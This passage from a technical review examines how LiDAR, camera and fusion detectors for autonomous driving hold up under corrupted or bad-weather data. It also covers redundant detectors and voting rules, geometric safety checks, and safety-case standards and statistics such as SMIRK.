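Kong and colleagues call their damaged version of the KITTI scans KITTI-C and score detectors on it in two ways. The resilience rate is the share of its clean score that a detector keeps. The corruption error compares how far a detector falls short of a perfect score with how far CenterPoint does:

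corruption error = 100 × Σ (1 − score) / Σ (1 − CenterPoint's score)

The sums cover the three strengths, and the final figure averages the results for the eight kinds of damage. Lower is better. In snow, for example, PV-RCNN scores 0.521 and CenterPoint 0.486, so PV-RCNN's corruption error is 100 × (1 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.486) = 93.

| | Clean mAP | Damaged mAP | Points lost | Share kept | Corruption error |
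|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 72.4 | 59.1 | 13.2 | 81.7% | 90.0 |
| SECOND | 68.5 | 56.8 | 11.7 | 82.9% | 95.9 |
| CenterPoint | 68.7 | 54.8 | 13.9 | 79.7% | 100.0 |
| PointPillars | 66.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 74.9% | 110.7 |

PV-RCNN beats PointPillars on every measure. SECOND's score falls less than PV-RCNN's in both absolute and relative terms, but PV-RCNN has the lower corruption error because it scores higher on the corrupted scans. The number of stages explains little about how much a detector's score falls, since SECOND and PointPillars are both single-stage, yet SECOND loses the least in this table and PointPillars the most.

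The measures differ even more on nuScenes. Of the five detectors tested there, PointPillars keeps the largest share of its score on corrupted data (77.2%) but has the worst corruption error. Its score on clean data is the lowest of the five, so it has fewer points to lose.

An engineer choosing a detector should compare scores on damaged data. The drop in score from clean to damaged data is more useful for judging how far a good-weather result can be trusted in bad weather.

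### The other KITTI-C

In 2023, Dong, Kang and colleagues published a different benchmark, also called KITTI-C, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. It has 24 kinds of damage at five strengths and covers camera images as well as laser scans. Anyone quoting a KITTI-C score needs to say which benchmark it comes from.

On this version, SECOND lost 13.7% of its score for cars, PV-RCNN 14.0%, PointPillars 16.5% and 3DSSD 24.3%. (The paper's text gives a loss of 13.61% for PointRCNN, but the figures in its table work out to 15.9%.) Dong and colleagues found no clear difference between single-stage and two-stage detectors, which contradicts Li and colleagues.

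They also note that PointPillars and 3DSSD, the two worst laser detectors, were designed for efficiency, and suggest that designing for speed may reduce robustness. But SECOND was also designed to speed up voxel detection, and it lost the smallest share of its accuracy.

The next table shows how many points PV-RCNN lost in simulated weather in each benchmark, although all three started from KITTI scans.

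| | Li and colleagues | Kong and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 44.2 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Rain | 25.1 | Not tested | 32.8 |
| Fog | 1.6 | 17.0 | 4.9 |

All three teams simulated fog with the same published method. Their results probably differ so much because they used different fog densities and scored different objects, since Kong and colleagues average over classes and the other two figures are for cars. A reported loss of "2 points in fog" is of little use without the fog density.

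Training data can matter more than a detector's architecture. In simulated rain, PointPillars' score fell from 78.4 to 36.2 on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, but stayed at 27.7 on their corrupted version of nuScenes. They think the detectors trained on nuScenes coped better because its recordings include real rain. The two datasets also differ in their scanners and scoring rules, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but the architecture is unlikely to explain the difference, since it was the same in both tests.

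Some of the worst failures start outside the detector. A car moves while its scanner turns, so software uses the car's estimated motion to line up the points. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to that estimate, the CenterPoint detector's mAP fell from 59.3 to 11.0. Testing the detector only on perfectly aligned scans would miss this weakness.

Simple fixes have helped little so far. When Li and colleagues trained on scans with parts of objects altered, the average loss fell only from 11.0 to 10.9 points. Filtering stray points out of the scans increased the loss to 13.6, probably because the filter also removed useful ones.

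### Cameras in bad conditions

Dong and colleagues tested four camera-only 3D detectors on their damaged version of nuScenes. FCOS3D and PGD, single-stage detectors that process each camera separately, lost 57% and 54% of their scores. DETR3D and BEVFormer, which use queries and combine all the cameras, lost 46% and 45%. Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to combining the views. Since the same two detectors also use queries, the test can't separate the two effects and doesn't show that transformers are more robust.

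They also conclude that camera-only detectors are extremely vulnerable, but the results depend on the condition.

| | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 |

BEVFormer lost nearly all of its score in snow and 21% in fog, where CenterPoint lost 26%. Simulated sunlight did not affect BEVFormer's score, but real sun glare can hide a pedestrian completely, so the simulation may be too mild.

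A ranking of detectors based on simulated damage may not hold on a real road, so photographs taken in real bad weather are a useful check. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 difficult road images. Some show real rain, snow or poor light, and others are ordinary photographs with artificial damage. With a minimum IoU of 0.5, RT-DETRv4 had a higher mAP than YOLOv5 on the naturally degraded images but a lower mAP on the artificially damaged ones.

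This comparison covers only two models, and RT-DETRv4 is years newer than YOLOv5, so the result may not apply to their whole families. For instance, the transformer RT-DETR-L lost its daytime lead over YOLOv12s on BDD100K's real night scenes.

The study's main purpose was to test ten vision-language models, general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 that take images and text. Zhou and colleagues drew rulers along the top and left edges of each image, then asked the models to list the objects and their coordinates. Gemini 3 reached an mAP of 69.5 at a minimum IoU of 0.5, higher than either specialised detector. When scores were averaged over stricter IoU limits as well, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead, with 42.0 to Gemini 3's 40.7.

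Without the rulers, Gemini 3's score at the 0.5 threshold fell to 52.5, and RT-DETRv4 beat every vision-language model on every measure.

The output format also limits the test. Zhou and colleagues asked the models for coordinates as fractions of the image size, to two decimal places. In an image 800 pixels wide, coordinates can then change only in steps of 8 pixels, so a pedestrian 12 pixels wide gets a box 8 or 16 pixels wide. The models also gave no confidence scores, so an engineer would have no threshold to adjust. Their AP isn't fully comparable with an ordinary detector's either, because AP is normally calculated by ranking boxes by score.

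Zhou and colleagues say that these models are generally too slow to run in real time in a car. The ten models were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more accurate.

### When a detector combines camera and laser data

A second sensor helps most when the data from only one sensor is corrupted. On Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, random noise in the laser points reduced PV-RCNN to 65.1 AP, while Focals Conv, which also uses camera images, still scored 82.1. Simulated snow corrupts both the images and the laser scans, and in that test Focals Conv scored 34.8, below PV-RCNN's 52.4. Adding a camera can therefore make a detector worse in such conditions if it was trained to rely on clear images.

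How a detector combines its sensors also matters. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors on nuScenes data with ten kinds of damage. It gives fog strength as visibility (300, 150 and 50 metres), which an engineer can compare with weather records.

CMT kept the largest share of its score. It sometimes trains on data from only one type of sensor, which prepares it for a failure of the other. SparseFusion, which runs largely separate detection branches for the camera and the laser, came second. TransFusion did much worse when the laser data was damaged, because it chooses its starting queries from the laser points alone.

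All three of these detectors use transformers, so their ranking couldn't have been predicted from the design family. The explanations are plausible, but Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test them, for example by retraining CMT with no sensors missing.

In 2026, Song and colleagues reported that their detector, RoboDistill, scores 85.5 AP in simulated snow on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, only 2.6 points below its score of 88.1 on clean data. Focals Conv, the detector it is based on, scores 34.8 in the same simulated snow.

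Much of this is due to how the detector was trained. Before training the full detector, Song and colleagues trained its image network to restore pictures damaged in the same ways as those in the benchmark. This step raised the detector's score in simulated rain from 56.8 to 86.8. It is a sensible way to prepare for known conditions, but the result gives little evidence of how the detector would handle types of damage left out of that training.

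RoboDistill also has weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. When the car's estimated motion was slightly wrong, the full detector scored lower on the damaged nuScenes data than a version without cameras (48.3 mAP versus 50.2). Its largest version is slow, running at three frames per second on an A100.

### Smoke on a real road

In July 2026 Zoox, which operates driverless taxis, issued a recall over smoke. None of the four corruption benchmarks includes smoke. Fog is the closest substitute, but the fog formula in *Robo3D* assumes uniform density, while a plume of smoke can hide one lane and leave the next clear. A detector could therefore do well in simulated fog and still miss a pedestrian walking out of a plume.

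Recall reports rarely include the detector's design. The Zoox recall is evidence that smoke is a problem on real roads, but it can't show whether a two-stage, single-stage or transformer detector works best in smoke.

### Objects outside the class list

A detector trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no correct label for a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. It may output a box with the wrong label, such as "car", or no box at all.

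Training can make a detector more likely to miss an object. If the training images contained unlabelled sofas, for example, all three designs learned to treat sofas as background, though in different ways.

| Detector | What training does with an unlabelled sofa | What an engineer could still log |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Uses its anchors as negative examples, then labels its proposals "background" | A proposal with a high objectness score |
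| YOLO | Lowers every class score in the cells that cover it | Weak scores for known classes |
| DETR | Trains the queries near it to output "no object" | A query's box and its rejected scores |
| PointPillars | Uses its anchors as negative examples | The laser points in its pillars |
| PV-RCNN | Does the same, and also reduces the weight of keypoints on it | The original laser points |

Faster R-CNN may have a small advantage with unfamiliar objects because its first stage only estimates whether a region contains an object of any class. That stage might propose a sofa, which resembles other solid objects, although the second stage would probably reject it. PV-RCNN is at a disadvantage because its keypoint weighting improves accuracy on known classes by suppressing everything outside the annotated boxes, including the sofa.

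These predictions are based on the designs, and none of the tests above checks them. The closest is PeSOTIF, which has a group of images that includes unusual objects such as overturned trucks. Gemini 3 had the highest recall on that group, and YOLOv5 found far fewer objects. But Zhou and colleagues told the vision-language models to choose from 11 classes, including "truck". The test therefore measures how well a model recognises unusual examples of familiar classes, not whether it detects objects outside those classes, such as a sofa.

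Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list of classes with written phrases. They compare the features of each box with those of a phrase, so an engineer can add "sofa" without collecting and annotating pictures of sofas, but someone still has to think of the phrase. A broad phrase such as "obstacle on the road" covers more objects, but it could also match shadows or plastic bags and make the car brake needlessly. Each phrase also needs its own threshold, as each class does.

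An engineer can test how any of these designs handles unfamiliar objects by leaving a familiar class, such as cyclists, out of its training labels. The engineer trains one copy of the detector on the training images with the cyclist boxes deleted, and another on only the images without cyclists. The engineer then runs both copies on test images with cyclists, at thresholds that give the same number of false alarms, and counts how many cyclists get a box under any label.

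If the copy trained without any cyclist images finds more cyclists than the other copy, the other copy probably missed some because it had learned to treat unlabelled cyclists as background. Labelling unusual objects as "other" might then help more than changing the architecture. If both copies miss most cyclists, the detector depends heavily on training examples of each kind of object, and the planner needs another way to detect obstacles in the road.

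## Adding a second detector or an independent check

If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, adding a second one with the same miss rate reduces the misses to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, only if their errors are independent. This means that the second detector is no more likely to miss the pedestrians that the first one missed than any others.

Suppose 2% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night. Each detector misses 40% of these and 0.2% of the others, or about 1% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

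0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² = 0.0032

That is about one pedestrian in 300, not one in 10,000.

When two detectors fail for the same reason, engineers call it common-cause failure. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that in classic studies, separately written programs sometimes failed on the same inputs, because they shared specifications and because some inputs were difficult. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), how much a second, different component helps depends mainly on how correlated the failures are.

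*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes from preliminary results that engineers can't assume neural networks fail independently, even when the networks use different data. *Detect2Rank* (2014) combined three older detectors and found no improvement on small objects, because all three mostly missed them.

### Counting shared errors

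In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how far detectors' errors overlap. They tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA.

For each image, they list every real object and every ghost box. A detector makes an error on an item if it misses a real object or draws the ghost. They then calculate

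coverage = 1 − average of (errors that all detectors share / items)

certainty = 1 − average of (errors that at least one detector makes / items)

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

Coverage and certainty can also be used to test whether two detectors' errors are independent. The sum (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty) equals the sum of the two detectors' error rates. If the errors were independent, the rate of shared errors would be at most the square of half that sum.

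| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Shared errors | Most expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 0.84 | 0.75 | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLO11n | 0.85 | 0.77 | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 0.85 | 0.72 | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 0.93 | 0.68 | 7.1% | 3.9% |

The YOLO pairs share about four times as many errors as independent detectors would, and even FCOS and SSD share almost twice as many.

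Nagao and Machida conclude that mixing architectures increases coverage. Their results only partly support this, because YOLOv8n paired with SSD does no better than two YOLO models. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, doesn't cross design families, since both are single-stage detectors. The four pairs with the highest coverage all include FCOS, so some of the gain may come from FCOS rather than from mixing.

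### Three voting rules

A car needs a single list of objects, so the software has to combine the detectors' outputs. It first groups overlapping boxes of the same class, then applies one of three rules:

- The affirmative rule keeps every group, even if only one detector drew a box.
- The consensus rule keeps a group if at least half the detectors contributed to it.
- The unanimous rule keeps a group only if all of them did.

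The affirmative rule reduces misses but keeps every detector's ghosts. The unanimous rule removes any ghost that the detectors don't share, but it loses a real object if even one detector misses it. In the pedestrian example, the affirmative rule misses 0.32% of pedestrians and the unanimous rule misses 1.7%, which is worse than using one detector. The consensus rule falls between them when there are three or more detectors, and is the same as the affirmative rule when there are two.

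In the CARLA test, YOLOv8n had an mAP of 52.2 and RT-DETR 53.0. Together they reached 58.1 with the affirmative rule, but only 52.1 with the unanimous one.

### Why coverage can rise while mAP falls

FCOS and SSD have the highest coverage of any pair, but their mAP with the affirmative rule is 55.1, lower than the 57.0 that FCOS scores alone. Adding SSD to a group of four detectors raised coverage from 0.950 to 0.956 and lowered mAP from 58.8 to 56.3.

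Coverage is the best result that any voting rule could achieve. Reaching it would mean accepting every correct box and rejecting every ghost that the detectors don't share, which no real rule can do. A ghost from only one detector even raises coverage, because it adds an item that the other detector got right by not reporting it.

Suppose detector A finds eight of ten pedestrians and draws no false boxes, so its coverage is 0.80. Detector B finds one of the two pedestrians that A missed, but also draws six false boxes. At least one detector is right on 15 of the 16 items (ten pedestrians and six false boxes), so coverage rises to 0.94. The affirmative rule keeps every object that either detector reports, so the car gets nine correct boxes and six false ones. If the false boxes have the lowest scores, AP rises from 0.80 to 0.90. If they have the highest scores, it falls to 0.54. A second detector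 can therefore lower mAP if its scores are too high compared with those of the first.

Adding cameras had a similar effect. Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. Coverage rose from 0.81 with the centre camera alone to 0.90, while mAP with the affirmative rule fell from 52.2 to 38.7. Unless the software corrects for the cameras' positions, the boxes from two neighbouring cameras for a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide are offset by half the pedestrian's width at any distance. Their IoU is then only 0.33, too low for them to count as the same person.

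### Fusing boxes on real road images

Bernotas tested all ten pairs of his five detectors on BDD100K with weighted boxes fusion, which averages the coordinates of matching boxes, weighting each box by its score. If one detector puts a car's left edge at pixel 400 with a score of 0.9 and another puts it at 412 with a score of 0.6, the fused edge is at (0.9 × 400 + 0.6 × 412) / 1.5 = 404.8.

| Pair | Fused mAP | Change from stronger member | Milliseconds per image |
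|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12s and RT-DETR-L | 30.8 | +0.9 | 26.9 |
| YOLOv8s and RT-DETR-L | 30.7 | +0.7 | 24.9 |
| YOLOv8s and YOLOv12s | 30.0 | +1.3 | 18.1 |
| RT-DETR-L and Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | −2.9 | 27.2 |
| YOLOv12s and RetinaNet | 22.2 | −6.5 | 22.8 |

All seven pairs containing Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet scored lower than the stronger detector in the pair did alone. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both draw many false boxes, and the fusion gave the two detectors in each pair equal weight. Bernotas suggests that poorly calibrated scores may have given the weaker detector too much influence. Recalibrating each detector's scores before fusion would test this.

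The biggest gain came from combining two YOLO models, so a pair doesn't need very different architectures to benefit. Neither study combined two copies of the same detector trained with different random seeds, which would show how much of the gain depends on having a second architecture.

The best pair took 17 milliseconds longer than RT-DETR-L alone, and a car at 45 mph travels 35 centimetres in that time. Running the two detectors on separate chips would save at most 6 milliseconds, because 11.5 of the pair's 26.9 milliseconds went to converting, moving and fusing the boxes.

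Averaging may raise mAP just by placing the boxes better, so a higher mAP doesn't show that the pair misses fewer people. Bernotas did not measure how many objects both detectors missed.

### Finding obstacles without a neural network

A second detector trained on the same kind of data may have the same weaknesses. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, an algorithm that needs no training. It finds obstacles from the geometry of a laser scan but does not classify them.

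The software works upwards through each vertical column of laser points, assuming that the lowest point is on the road. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, while on the back of a car it is about 90 degrees. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the software marks the point as an obstacle.

On a flat road, this rule always detects an upright obstacle if two beams hit it. The slope from the last road point to the first obstacle point is some angle α, and the slope between the two obstacle points is 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so the larger is at least 45 degrees.

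An engineer can use the beam angles to calculate the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect. For the main scanner in the Waymo dataset, the minimum height is below 50 centimetres throughout its 75-metre range. At 75 metres, the obstacle must also be at least about 18 centimetres wide.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather Waymo scenes with 7,565 annotated obstacles that the car could have hit before stopping. An automatic comparison found 163 apparent misses. The researchers checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate annotations and ten to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, leaving no real misses. This is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 annotated obstacles are the same objects in consecutive frames.

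### A speed limit with a guarantee

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this algorithm to check a complete driving system. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the main detector missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the check applies the brakes.

The car can avoid a stationary obstacle if its speed is no higher than

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. In the paper's simulation, a is 7.5 m/s², L is 0.01 seconds and the obstacle is 75 centimetres high. The result is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the limit would be 47 km/h.

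The assumed delay is too short, since the check's two steps took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds in the paper's own timing test. Using their sum of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only to 63 km/h, but a guarantee should use the longest delay.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle and deleted that vehicle from the main detector's output. Below the calculated limit, the check prevented every collision that braking from the start would have prevented. Above the limit, there were more collisions.

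### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian walking into the car's path. The check may still trigger braking for the pedestrian, but possibly too late. The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, so they could in principle discard a real obstacle.

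The algorithm can also miss low or thin objects, surfaces that slope by less than 10 degrees, and materials that absorb the laser light or reflect it away. It needs a laser point on the road in front of the obstacle, so Waymo's roof scanner can't check the nearest 6.7 metres without data from lower scanners.

Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze divides the scanner's range by ten and dense fog by 100. A 100-metre range would then fall to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog, and the formula would give speed limits of about 44 and 13 km/h.

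The check also doesn't help if the main detector has found the obstacle but the car responds badly. It would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because that car's system had a bounding box for the pedestrian for almost the whole approach.

### Needless braking

The original check treats its whole field of view as the car's own lane, so it may brake for a harmless obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by using lane markings detected by the main driving system. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane that the main system missed, eases off the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest.

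This makes the check depend on a neural network again. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because obstacle detection and lane detection don't use each other's output. But in their test system, one network produces both from the same camera and laser data. A fault in anything the two share could hide an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. Bansal and colleagues also say the check must not use anything the obstacle detector relies on, and a shared network seems to break that rule indirectly.

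A monitor can also look for signs of failure inside the detector, as *TRIM* (2026) does by tracking a laser detector's internal activations over time. It needs no retraining, and on nuScenes it recognised failures better than a similar monitor that used single frames. It could provide a useful warning, but it isn't an independent check because it relies on the same scan and network as the detector.

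### A second architecture or a second sensor?

The next table compares three possible backups for a camera detector. The entries are predictions from how each system works, not test results.

| Cause of a miss | Another camera detector | A trained laser detector | A geometric laser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor anchor sizes or NMS limit | May find the object | May find the object | May find the object |
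| Sun glare or darkness | Likely to fail too | May find the object | May find the object |
| Object outside the class list | Likely to fail too | Likely to fail too | May find the object |
| Dense fog | Likely to fail too | Likely to fail too | Likely to fail too |
| Person hidden behind a van | Will fail too | Will fail too | Will fail too |

A second architecture mainly protects against faults in the first detector's design. A second sensor also protects against some failures of the first sensor. If a camera image contains no trace of a pedestrian, for example, no detector can find the pedestrian in that image. But the two sensors need separate processing. If one network combines camera and laser data into a single list of boxes, a fault in that network can remove an object that both sensors picked up.

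To measure the benefit, an engineer can run both systems on the same recordings and count the pedestrians missed by each system and by both. Suppose each system misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 30 of those are missed by both. The second system then finds 70% of the pedestrians the first one misses. But the 30 joint misses are 0.3% of all pedestrians, and if the systems' errors were independent, only about one joint miss would be expected.

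Unless the engineer can justify assuming that the two systems' errors are independent, it takes about 30,000 separate encounters without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that joint misses occur in fewer than 0.01% of encounters. The engineer should also examine each joint miss. If most of them involve people in dark clothing at night, a third camera detector is unlikely to help much, and a thermal camera might be a better choice.

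## Building the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. One claim might be that the detector finds pedestrians within 50 metres on dry roads in daylight. The engineer supports this claim with requirements, test results and an explanation of why the tests are enough. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument.

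### Four standards and a missed pedestrian

| Standard | What it covers | A pedestrian missed for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hardware and software faults | A coding mistake corrupts the list of boxes |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built, but not well enough | NMS deletes a person walking beside another |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in road vehicles | The training images contain no wheelchair users |
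| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor | The developer claims safety at night but tested only by day |

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. They point out that under ISO 26262, engineers take the specification as given and are expected to resolve every error they find. No detector finds every pedestrian within 50 metres every time, so engineers could never finish resolving perception errors.

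ISO 21448 fills part of this gap. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example on long test drives. The Tempe crash is the kind of failure the standard covers, because the rule that erased the pedestrian's tracking history worked as Uber had written it.

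ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for data, training and on-road monitoring. UL 4600, a US standard, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address, but leaves the methods to the developer.

None of the four prescribes a two-stage, single-stage or transformer detector. How the car is used matters more than the type of detector. ISO 26262 rates hazards from A to D by severity, exposure and how easily someone can prevent the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rating table, in which a common and potentially fatal hazard is rated B if a driver can easily control it and D if nobody can. The same detector may therefore have to meet stricter requirements in a driverless taxi than in a car with an attentive driver.

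Some hazards get no safety level under ISO 26262 but still require an assessment of the remaining risk under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers hands-off driving. This hazard gets no safety level because the driver remains responsible.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code and data, along with a full safety case for its machine-learning part, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method that produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

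SMIRK is specified only for a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a small YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called the safety cage, then reconstructs the detected object from a compressed version. If the reconstruction is poor, SMIRK treats the object as unlike the training data and doesn't brake. The cage is meant to prevent needless braking for cones and other objects.

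The simulator had eight human figures. Each one crossed or walked along the road in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Three figures went into the development data and two into internal tests. The other three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, went into the final verification data. A separate company ran the verification, so the developers never tuned the detector on those images.

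Borg and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false boxes below their limit on the development data. The table shows the results on the 208,884 verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
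| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone draws too many false boxes, and with the cage it fails the last requirement, which is that 99% of sequences must pass. Borg and colleagues count that requirement as met because their results table gives the limit on failures as 3% instead of 1%.

Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false boxes and 2,762 correct ones. All the correct boxes it removed were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent, and 2,546 of them showed the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked too different from those of the three figures in the development data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as unfamiliar, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking for the whole encounter.

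The complete system then drove through 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones. It braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, but hit two of the pedestrians. One of them started 20 metres from the car and ran towards it. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian, although about a second of full braking would have cut its speed by several metres per second. According to the log, the brake signal followed the radar's warning without delay, so the warning itself may have come late.

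Borg and colleagues acknowledge many gaps. The simulated scenes contain little that a detector could mistake for a person, and all pedestrians have the same radar signature. The cage is unreliable within 10 metres, so SMIRK switches it off there. The detector also missed 16% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image. Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real car. SMIRK is valuable mainly because outsiders can check its safety argument line by line.

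### Where the targets come from

The 93% target in SMIRK comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked in their simulator, but they did not calculate it from an acceptable number of injuries.

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for each component. They argue that nobody has done this for cars that drive without constant supervision. ISO 21448 recommends such a translation but is vague about how to do it.

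One reply is that an annex to ISO 21448 does contain a method, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) set out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. It breaks the risk into a chain of probabilities. For missed pedestrians, a simple version is

acceptable miss rate per encounter = R / (E × H)

where R is the acceptable number of collisions per kilometre, E is the number of encounters per kilometre with a pedestrian in the car's path, and H is the chance that a complete miss leads to a collision. Suppose society accepts one such collision in 10 million kilometres, the car has one encounter every 100 kilometres, and one miss in ten ends in a collision. The detector may then miss one pedestrian in 10,000.

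E and H are hard to measure and can depend on the car's own behaviour. The result also applies to whole encounters, while SMIRK's 7% limit applies to single images, so that limit doesn't determine the risk to a pedestrian. A detector at the limit would miss a pedestrian in all five images of about one in 600,000 five-image sequences if misses were independent, but in seven out of 100 if they always occurred together.

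Abbaspour and colleagues derive targets for a system that checks whether a car is on a permitted road. They require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The system produces at least five scores a second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours, so the first target would allow 1,800 false classifications in the time the second allows one. They present the numbers only as an illustration, but the mismatch supports the complaint that a list of component targets can look complete without following from the risk.

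BMW's method estimates each component's error rate from data, simulates many hazardous situations and checks which errors contribute most to the risk. This approach is more convincing, but it needs far more data than a detector benchmark provides. A general standard could hardly supply the final number, because that number depends on the roads, the speed and any backup system.

### How many encounters are enough?

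If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. A target of one miss in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 encounters without a miss. A test that allows some misses has to be longer.

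| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate | With 1,000 encounters | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.63% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05% | 105,000 |

The engineer has to choose the row before the test starts. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a failed test until it passes gives an unsafe system more chances to pass by luck.

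An estimated miss rate can also be well below its upper bound. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a sensor misses none of 1,000 pedestrians. They estimate its miss rate as 1/1,002, or 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound is 0.3%.

SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and again in 25 slightly altered copies. Even if these 50 runs were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 6%. Borg and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction, so they were not a random sample either.

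The 202,712 verification images with pedestrians look like much stronger evidence, but they come from only 1,848 scenarios, with about 110 images in each. If a detector misses a person in one image, it will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter. With ρ = 0.9, SMIRK's images are worth about 2,050 independent ones. Even that is generous, because all the scenarios share three human figures. If the safety cage rejects one construction worker's clothes, hundreds more scenarios with the same figure won't show how it treats other workers.

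### From each hand-set choice to a piece of evidence

Engineers can use a detector's hand-set choices to decide where to look for failures, since each choice makes certain failures more likely. A requirement such as "miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000" doesn't provide this information.

| Choice | Hazard | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size and cell spacing (camera detectors) | Distant people cover too few cells | Pedestrians at increasing distances | Miss rate by distance, compared with stopping distance |
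| Anchor sizes and shapes (Faster R-CNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN) | Children or wheelchair users match no anchor well | People of many sizes and postures | Best anchor IoU and miss rate for each group |
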